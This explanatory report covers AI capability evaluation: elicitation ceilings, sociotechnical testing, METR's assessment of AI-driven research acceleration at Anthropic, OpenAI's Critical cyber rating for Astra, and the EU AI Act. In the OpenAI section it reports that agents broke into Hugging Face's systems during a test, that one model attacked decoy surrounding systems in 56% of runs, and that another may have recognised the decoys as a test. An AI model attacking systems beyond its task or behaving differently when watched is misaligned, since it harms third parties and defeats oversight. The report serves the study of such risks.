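Beth Barnes of METR says in the AXRP podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that the organisation's basic mission is to keep dangerous AI from taking the world by surprise. Testing a model with typical users would be a poor way to do that, because after its release millions of people may try prompts that the evaluators never thought of, and other companies may build better tools around it. If the weights are public, people can also train it further. An evaluator who had tested the eviction model only with hurried tenants would have reported 60%, and a simple questionnaire to collect the missing facts could then have raised the score to 90% without any change to the model.

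Harding and Sharadin's account supports using extra training in such tests. If a model can do a task after a little extra training, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard an ability is to bring out. An ability that anyone could unlock for $50 would be a more urgent problem than one that required $5 million.

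Developers also test today's models for signs of what later ones will do. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual process in their safety plans. Developers identify ways a future model could cause harm, decide which simpler abilities would appear first, and test for those. If a model has one, the developer stops development or deployment until it has taken sufficient precautions. This works only if the simpler ability appears long enough before the dangerous one. The gap may be short if models improve as quickly as they seemed to on the UK's hardest cyber range.

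A ceiling shows what is possible, but not whether or when people will achieve it. In the medical-advice trial, chatbots that identified nearly all the conditions on their own gave their users no advantage over a control group. Evaluators also sometimes discount failures they consider accidental, such as a broken tool, and METR warns in its evaluation guide that doing so wrongly can set the ceiling too high.

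Even an agent's best measured performance depends on the test environment. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives agents several attempts at each task. An agent's ceiling is the share of tasks it solves at least once, and its floor is the share it solves every time, so an agent can have a ceiling of 90% and a floor of zero. All 13 models tested had a lower ceiling in one altered environment than in the original.

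The result shows that researchers who report a capability ceiling need to describe the environment as well as the prompt. The models may still have had the underlying ability, because four attempts are a light form of elicitation. A determined user could try hundreds or build tools for the new environment.

### Why others test people and models together

Engineers who assess a self-driving car specify the roads, speed limits and weather in which it will operate. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety. They contrast it with upstream work on language models, which does not specify where people will use the models. An example is testing whether a model will explain how to make a bomb.

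Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that context determines whether a capability causes harm, and call capability testing "critical, but insufficient". They propose evaluating three layers: the system's capabilities, people's interaction with it, and its effects on society. For misinformation, a capability test can show how often a model makes false statements. Whether people believe those statements depends on who reads them and whether the product labels them as AI-generated. Damage to public knowledge also depends on institutions, such as newspapers that check facts.

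Some harms arise from combinations of parts that each work as intended. The eviction model's answer that a notice is probably invalid may be correct, and a tenant may sensibly trust it, but if thousands of tenants stop seeking legal help, those with difficult cases may lose their homes. No test of the model alone, however realistic, would reveal that harm. Society also affects the model itself, since the opinions of the people who label its training data influence how it behaves.

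Weidinger and colleagues reviewed the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found few that covered human interaction or wider effects. Evaluating these is still difficult because, as they acknowledged, nobody can list every use of a general-purpose system in advance. They suggest starting with hypothetical high-risk uses and monitoring what happens after release.

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want evaluators to measure the change in a person instead of the quality of the model's output:

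**utility = what a person can do after using the system − what they could do before**

Evaluators can measure immediate help by replacing the "before" term with what the person could do unaided at the same time, which makes utility much the same as uplift. They measure lasting change by testing people without AI after weeks or months of use. If the housing advisers were right 94% of the time before they had the model, 95% with it, and 88% without it a year later, the model would have raised their accuracy by one point but lowered their unaided accuracy by six. A benchmark can't detect this loss, even with harder questions.

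Mondal and Bhardwaj support their argument with 28 cases in which, they say, strong benchmark results did not lead to real-world benefits. In one, an algorithm used predicted healthcare costs to estimate patients' medical needs. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same risk score. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved this problem, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

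The cases are good evidence that such gaps occur, but not of how common they are, because Mondal and Bhardwaj collected failures and did not count the cases in which a benchmark correctly predicted success. Several cases involve older, non-generative systems, such as hospital alarms and a risk score for criminal sentencing. In one, they cite memory research to suggest that AI summaries probably weaken learning, but they did not measure that effect in a deployment. They conclude that benchmark results are "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of utility, which is a more modest claim than a reader might expect from their list of failures.

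FRAME, a research forum based at Virginia State University, plans to compare the two kinds of test. *Real-World AI Evaluation* describes panels of people who work through realistic tasks with an AI system in their own way, while scripted sessions run the same tasks automatically. The forum calls the variation in how people ask, interpret and adapt "user entropy". It wants to measure this variation, which most benchmarks try to remove. In the eviction example, the scripted sessions might give 90% and the panels 60%, and the records could show what caused the 30-point gap. The white paper has no results yet, so it can't show how often scripted tests are good enough on their own.

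Testing models only together with people would also lose information that applies in many settings. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* describes a method that scores tasks on 18 dimensions, such as how much attention and reasoning they require and how unusual they are. Once a model has done enough of these tasks, researchers can profile its abilities and predict its results on new ones. Such predictions would fail if nothing about a model carried over from one setting to another. But the predictions are about new tasks, and a model that performs predictably on a new legal question may still depend on a tenant to describe the facts.

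### Separating capability from use for some purposes

Narayanan and Kapoor take an intermediate position in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. For example, a phishing email can look like an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The danger is in the linked page, which the model never sees, so a model that refused to help with any phishing would have to refuse to write emails.

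A model that never wrote anything false could also help with disinformation. An attacker could ask it for an accurate summary of a news story and add misleading context separately. The essay cites research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about whether a model is safe, and it allows that there are facts about what a model can do. Evaluators don't need to know who will receive an email to test whether a model can write a persuasive one. Whether the email does harm, however, depends on the sender's purpose and the recipient's spam filter. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want testers to keep red teaming models, but as an early warning of what attackers will be able to do. They think most defences against misuse should be outside the model, for example in email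 scanners.

They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also listed intimate images made without consent at first, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown consented. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Since the original essay already accepts exceptions, the disagreement is mostly about how many there are.

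Agents have weakened the phishing example since 2024. If one agent writes the email, builds the fake login page and sends the message, it has enough information to recognise the fraud. Careful attackers can still divide the work between several models, so the argument continues to apply to them.

Separating capability from use also helps researchers find the cause of a poor result. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, tests models on the same task with no help on the earlier steps, with correct answers to those steps, and with false answers to them. Researchers could similarly add the missing facts to the hurried tenants' messages and test the eviction model again. If its accuracy rose to 90%, the developer should make it ask for those facts. If its answers to the original messages were already right, the tenants must have misunderstood or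 ignored them, and the developer should improve how the model explains its conclusions.

### Checking whether results hold across settings

A workable rule is that capability can be separated from the setting of use for a particular purpose if the result that matters for that purpose stays the same across realistic settings, even if the scores differ. That result could be which model is best, or whether a model passes a required standard.

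| Setting | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with complete files | 90% | 85% |
| Hurried tenants | 60% | 70% |
| Trained advisers | 95% | 92% |

The charity can choose between the models by testing them alone, because Model A is better both alone and with advisers. That test would not show the city which model to choose, because Model B is better with hurried tenants. If the required standard is 55%, both models pass in every setting. At 80%, both pass alone and with advisers but fail with tenants, so testing them alone would mislead the city about both.

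Capability is easiest to separate from the setting of use when nobody has to interpret the output. For example, a proof that a computer can check is valid no matter who asked for it. An agent that handles a whole task from clear instructions also gives a hurried user fewer chances to affect the result, though its software and surroundings still matter. Advice is the hardest to separate from its setting, because it has no effect until someone understands it and acts on it.

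Some evidence suggests that changing the test conditions could reorder models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studied safety benchmarks with different question formats and scaffolds, including map-reduce, which splits a task into parts. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, the change in score under map-reduce correlated at −0.41 with the original score. Higher scores therefore tended to fall more or rise less, which brings models' scores closer together and can change their order. However, the paper notes that the change is calculated from the original score, so random errors in that score could produce a negative correlation on their own.

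Results depend on the task as well as the scaffold. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the 18-dimension method, profiles 15 models and finds that newer ones are generally better, but not on every ability. A ranking from reasoning tasks may therefore be wrong for work that depends mainly on knowledge. An organisation could use such profiles to decide which differences between settings to test with people.

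### Where the rule fails

Showing that a result holds across settings requires the expensive studies that a cheap test was supposed to replace. The rule saves money only if it also holds for the next generation of models, and it may not. For example, if a new model asks hurried tenants for missing facts, the old relationship between a model's score on its own and its score with tenants will no longer apply. Repeating the study with a few people after each major release would catch a large change at moderate cost.

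A stable ranking can also lead to a bad choice, because even the best model may be worse than using no model. If hurried tenants were right 75% of the time without AI, the city should use neither model on its website, even though Model B would still beat Model A there.

Chance can reverse the ranking of two similar models even if the setting makes no difference. Suppose one model is right on 90% of all possible cases and another on 88%, and evaluators test each on its own random sample of 100. The weaker model will score higher nearly 30% of the time. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance how large a difference matters and ignore smaller reversals.

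The model with the higher average score can be much worse for some users. In a hypothetical city, 80% of tenants write in their first language and 20% don't. With one model, 95% of the first group and 40% of the second reach the right conclusion, for an average of 84%. With another, the figures are 85% and 70%, for an average of 82%. The first model might have the higher average in every neighbourhood and every month, but choosing it would leave a fifth of tenants much worse off. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this problem distributional concealment and recommend reporting results separately for each group of users.

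For severe misuse, evaluators should act on the worst result rather than look for stable results across settings, as those who measure a model's maximum capability already do. If a model gives no dangerous help in nine settings and a great deal in the tenth, an attacker will use the tenth. Even a reassuring result in all ten covers only the settings tested, because an attacker can build another with better tools, more attempts or extra training.

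## How safety assessments and laws combine capability and use

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. If the models are good at this work, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and outsiders would have less time to prepare. Benchmarks can't measure this effect because it depends on how a company's researchers use the models. Public usage data rarely cover that use. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study evidence of both capability and use.

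### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the assessment between August 12 and October 29, with staff time equal to about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from different stages of training, figures for computing power and staffing, records of AI use, and internal forecasts. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

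METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3, and its team did not all agree. To reach this conclusion, METR had to show that the models were improving faster, rule out extra computing power as the cause, and judge how much of the remaining speedup was due to AI.

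METR measured the pace of capability gains with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave an estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

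Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and newer internal models raised it to 1.9. With public models alone, a reader could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace.

At first, a one-time jump in an index is hard to tell from a lasting increase in its pace. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year. If the pace doubles, it gains 30 points in each of the next two years. If one unusually good model adds 15 points and the pace stays the same, the index also gains 30 points in the first year, but only 15 in the second. After the first year, analysts can tell the two apart only by looking at the scores of models released during that year.

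METR considered a lasting change more plausible because of the unreleased models. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fitted quite well. Under that fit, Anthropic has still sped up, but progress next year would be slower than METR's main estimate implies.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. As a rough calculation, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7.

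Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on LessWrong, offers a different explanation, that Anthropic may have got the same gain OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that increase, because they were not yet good enough.

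This explanation is a serious alternative because it accounts for why each company sped up once, at different times. It would look much weaker if OpenAI's pace doubled again as its researchers came to rely on agents. METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, which could also help settle the question, but readers can't check how METR weighed that data.

### What readers could not see

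Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered.

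*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The finding matters a great deal for forecasts, but it depends on some of the redacted evidence. Readers who trust METR can conclude that the pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, but the evidence outsiders can check supports only a range of 1.1 to 2.9 and gives much less reason to credit AI with the increase.

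Readers who rely on METR's judgement also need to know about its independence. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

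### Eight times, twelve times and twice

Three measures of the change at Anthropic give very different figures.

| Measure | Increase | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code shipped per engineer, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times | Amount of code |
| Staff's estimates in informal polls, October 2026 | About 12 times | Speed at their own work |
| Capability index, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times | Improvement in the models |

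The code figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. As in other studies of programming, the amount of code can grow much faster than what people achieve with it. The staff figure comes from emoji votes in the company's chat rooms, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

The last two figures could still both be right. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that staff must have sped up far more than the models' progress has. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. Suppose each adds one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while compute still adds one, methods must improve three times as fast, adding three units a year.

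Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

**research progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)**

Tripling research progress with the same computing power would take nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the speedup in methods at two to three times, which implies four to nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times as much, close to the staff's figure of twelve.

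This match only weakly supports either figure, because Cotra had to assume how much labour matters relative to computing power. If labour had twice the weight, tripling research progress would take about 5.2 times as much labour instead of nine times as much. The calculation does show why a company can't infer the pace of its models' progress from how productive its staff feel.

### A threshold near the middle of the range

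Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI automation must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

The evidence is consistent with either answer. A factor of 1.9 is just short of two, and the interval extends well above and below that. METR's comparison period also differs from the one in the policy. dprkay reads the new pace on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before. If Anthropic had once sustained a hypothetical 20 points a year without much help from AI, the ratio would be 1.45. METR warned that a slow period before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger.

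Anthropic described the speedup differently to different audiences. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same report Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Cotra reports that by November, Anthropic was writing in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

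An assessor can judge the immediate danger from a model to be low without being sure whether the model has crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

An earlier review shows more clearly how a verdict can depend on the choice of evidence. Anthropic argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, based partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". With only that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR accepted it because its own tests showed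 limits to the model's abilities, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised similar doubts about a later staff survey and asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how its staff use a model. The highest cyber rating in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, depends only on what a model can do. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

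- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack and carry it out from start to finish against well-protected targets.

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for its coming model, Astra. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model at that level.

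OpenAI first tested Astra on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, and it scored 100%. The company worried that its training data included some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a browser and an operating system, both well-protected. It found new flaws in both, escaped the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and turned an ordinary account on the operating system into one with full control.

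Whether this meets the first condition depends on how "many" is interpreted. The examples OpenAI published cover one browser and one operating system, so the company had to judge that Astra would succeed against other targets. Defenders had tried hard to secure both systems, which supports that judgement. Tests on more systems could have supported it further, but waiting for a third or fourth example adds risk once a model can break into software that a great many people use.

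The rating requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the model, encryption of its saved copies, and monitoring. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it tested these protections. At launch, it limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. It warned other users that the safeguards might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by defenders.

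OpenAI also used evidence from a real incident. During a security test, agents running on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It then built decoy targets to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but less so if Astra recognised the decoys as a test.

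A company has several reasons to act on a rating like this before it observes harm. The first successful attack could be very harmful, and officials may learn of it late, as they did in the autumn of 2026. If the developer has published the model's weights by then, it can't take them back. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can also cause damage before release, when there is no customer use to study. And if safeguards work, usage logs will contain few successful attacks, which a company could mistake for proof that the safeguards were unnecessary.

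Acting early also has drawbacks, because a defender who can't use the model may leave a flaw unfixed, and a competitor with weaker safeguards may win customers. OpenAI sets the threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. An outside evaluator with the same evidence might judge the safeguards more strictly, because it would not lose sales from a delay.

### Compute, users and incidents in the EU AI Act

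The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses tests but adds evidence of how widely people use a model. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply to models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common approximation is:

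**training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens**

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the limit. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would take half as many, which is below the limit.

Training compute is an indirect measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before anyone has used the model. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the limit or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A fixed limit can become outdated because better training methods let a smaller model do what once required a larger one. The Act therefore allows the Commission to change the limit and to designate models below it.

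For these designations, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII, a list that covers resources, abilities and reach.

| Criteria in Annex XIII | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters, quality or size of the training data, training compute | Resources |
| Types of input and output, benchmark results, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, access to tools | Capability |
| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach among firms |
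| Number of registered end users | Reach among people |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model with 10,000 registered business users has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Commission still has to decide whether to classify the model as posing systemic risk. The Act gives no figure for end users. According to recital 111, part of the Act's introductory text, a model can present systemic risk through either its capabilities or its reach. Including reach makes sense for ordinary failures, because if thousands of firms rely on a mediocre model to sort invoices, one fault could disrupt all of them at once.

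The number of registered users is a rough measure of adoption, with the same faults as a survey that counts firms. A software company counts as one business user even if it builds a model into a product with millions of customers, and people who run an open-weight model themselves may not register at all.

After release, a little extra training or better tools can also bring out abilities that the original developer's tests missed. Yet in guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company that modifies someone else's model should take on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. This threshold spares small firms a great deal of paperwork.

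Once people are using a model, incident reports add evidence of harm. Under the EU AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of models with systemic risk must report these incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers sets specific deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm.

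These reports can reveal failures that no test covered. But like other incident records, they miss harm that nobody connects to a model, as can happen when a patient follows a chatbot's bad advice.

The Act regulates some products by their purpose instead of their number of users. A system that ranks job applicants can count as high-risk, while a holiday planner built on the same model usually does not. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. It is therefore debatable whether the Act covers a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research, which was the main subject of METR's assessment.

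### Matching the evidence to the decision

How long to wait for usage data depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. As a rough rule, acting early is worthwhile if:

**chance of harm × size of harm × share prevented > cost of acting**

Suppose a company estimates a 1% chance that releasing a model without restrictions would cause $20 billion of damage before usage data revealed the problem. The expected loss is $200 million, so a delay that costs $50 million is worthwhile if it would reduce that loss by more than a quarter. The company can't know the probability precisely, but a delay that is worthwhile at 1% would also be worthwhile at 2% or 5%.

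With support for workers, by contrast, a government can start with a small programme and move the money as hiring data arrive. It can't recover money spent on retraining people for the wrong jobs, but it can still help those it missed. A medical regulator has less reason to act on test scores alone, because it can require a trial with patients before approval.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Cost of waiting for usage data | Cost of acting on test scores alone |
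|---|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Capability tests with safeguards off, tests of the safeguards, incidents during development | A severe attack may come first, and nobody can recall published weights | Useful work stops, including work by defenders, to prevent harm that few people have the motive or means to cause |
| Plan job support | Hiring and employment by occupation, AI use weighted to the workforce, exposure scores as an early warning | People who lose a job, or never get a first one, go without help for months | Money goes to jobs where AI is capable but little used, or where it increases demand for workers |
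| Approve a medical use | Trials with the patients or doctors who will use it, then monitoring of their health | Patients go without a tool that could have helped them | Patients get a tool that does well alone but doesn't improve their decisions |
| Set security rules | Cyber tests, the cost of an attack, incident reports, the time open models take to catch up | Organisations fix their weaknesses after attackers have used them | Organisations prepare for unusual attacks and neglect the familiar weaknesses that most attackers use |
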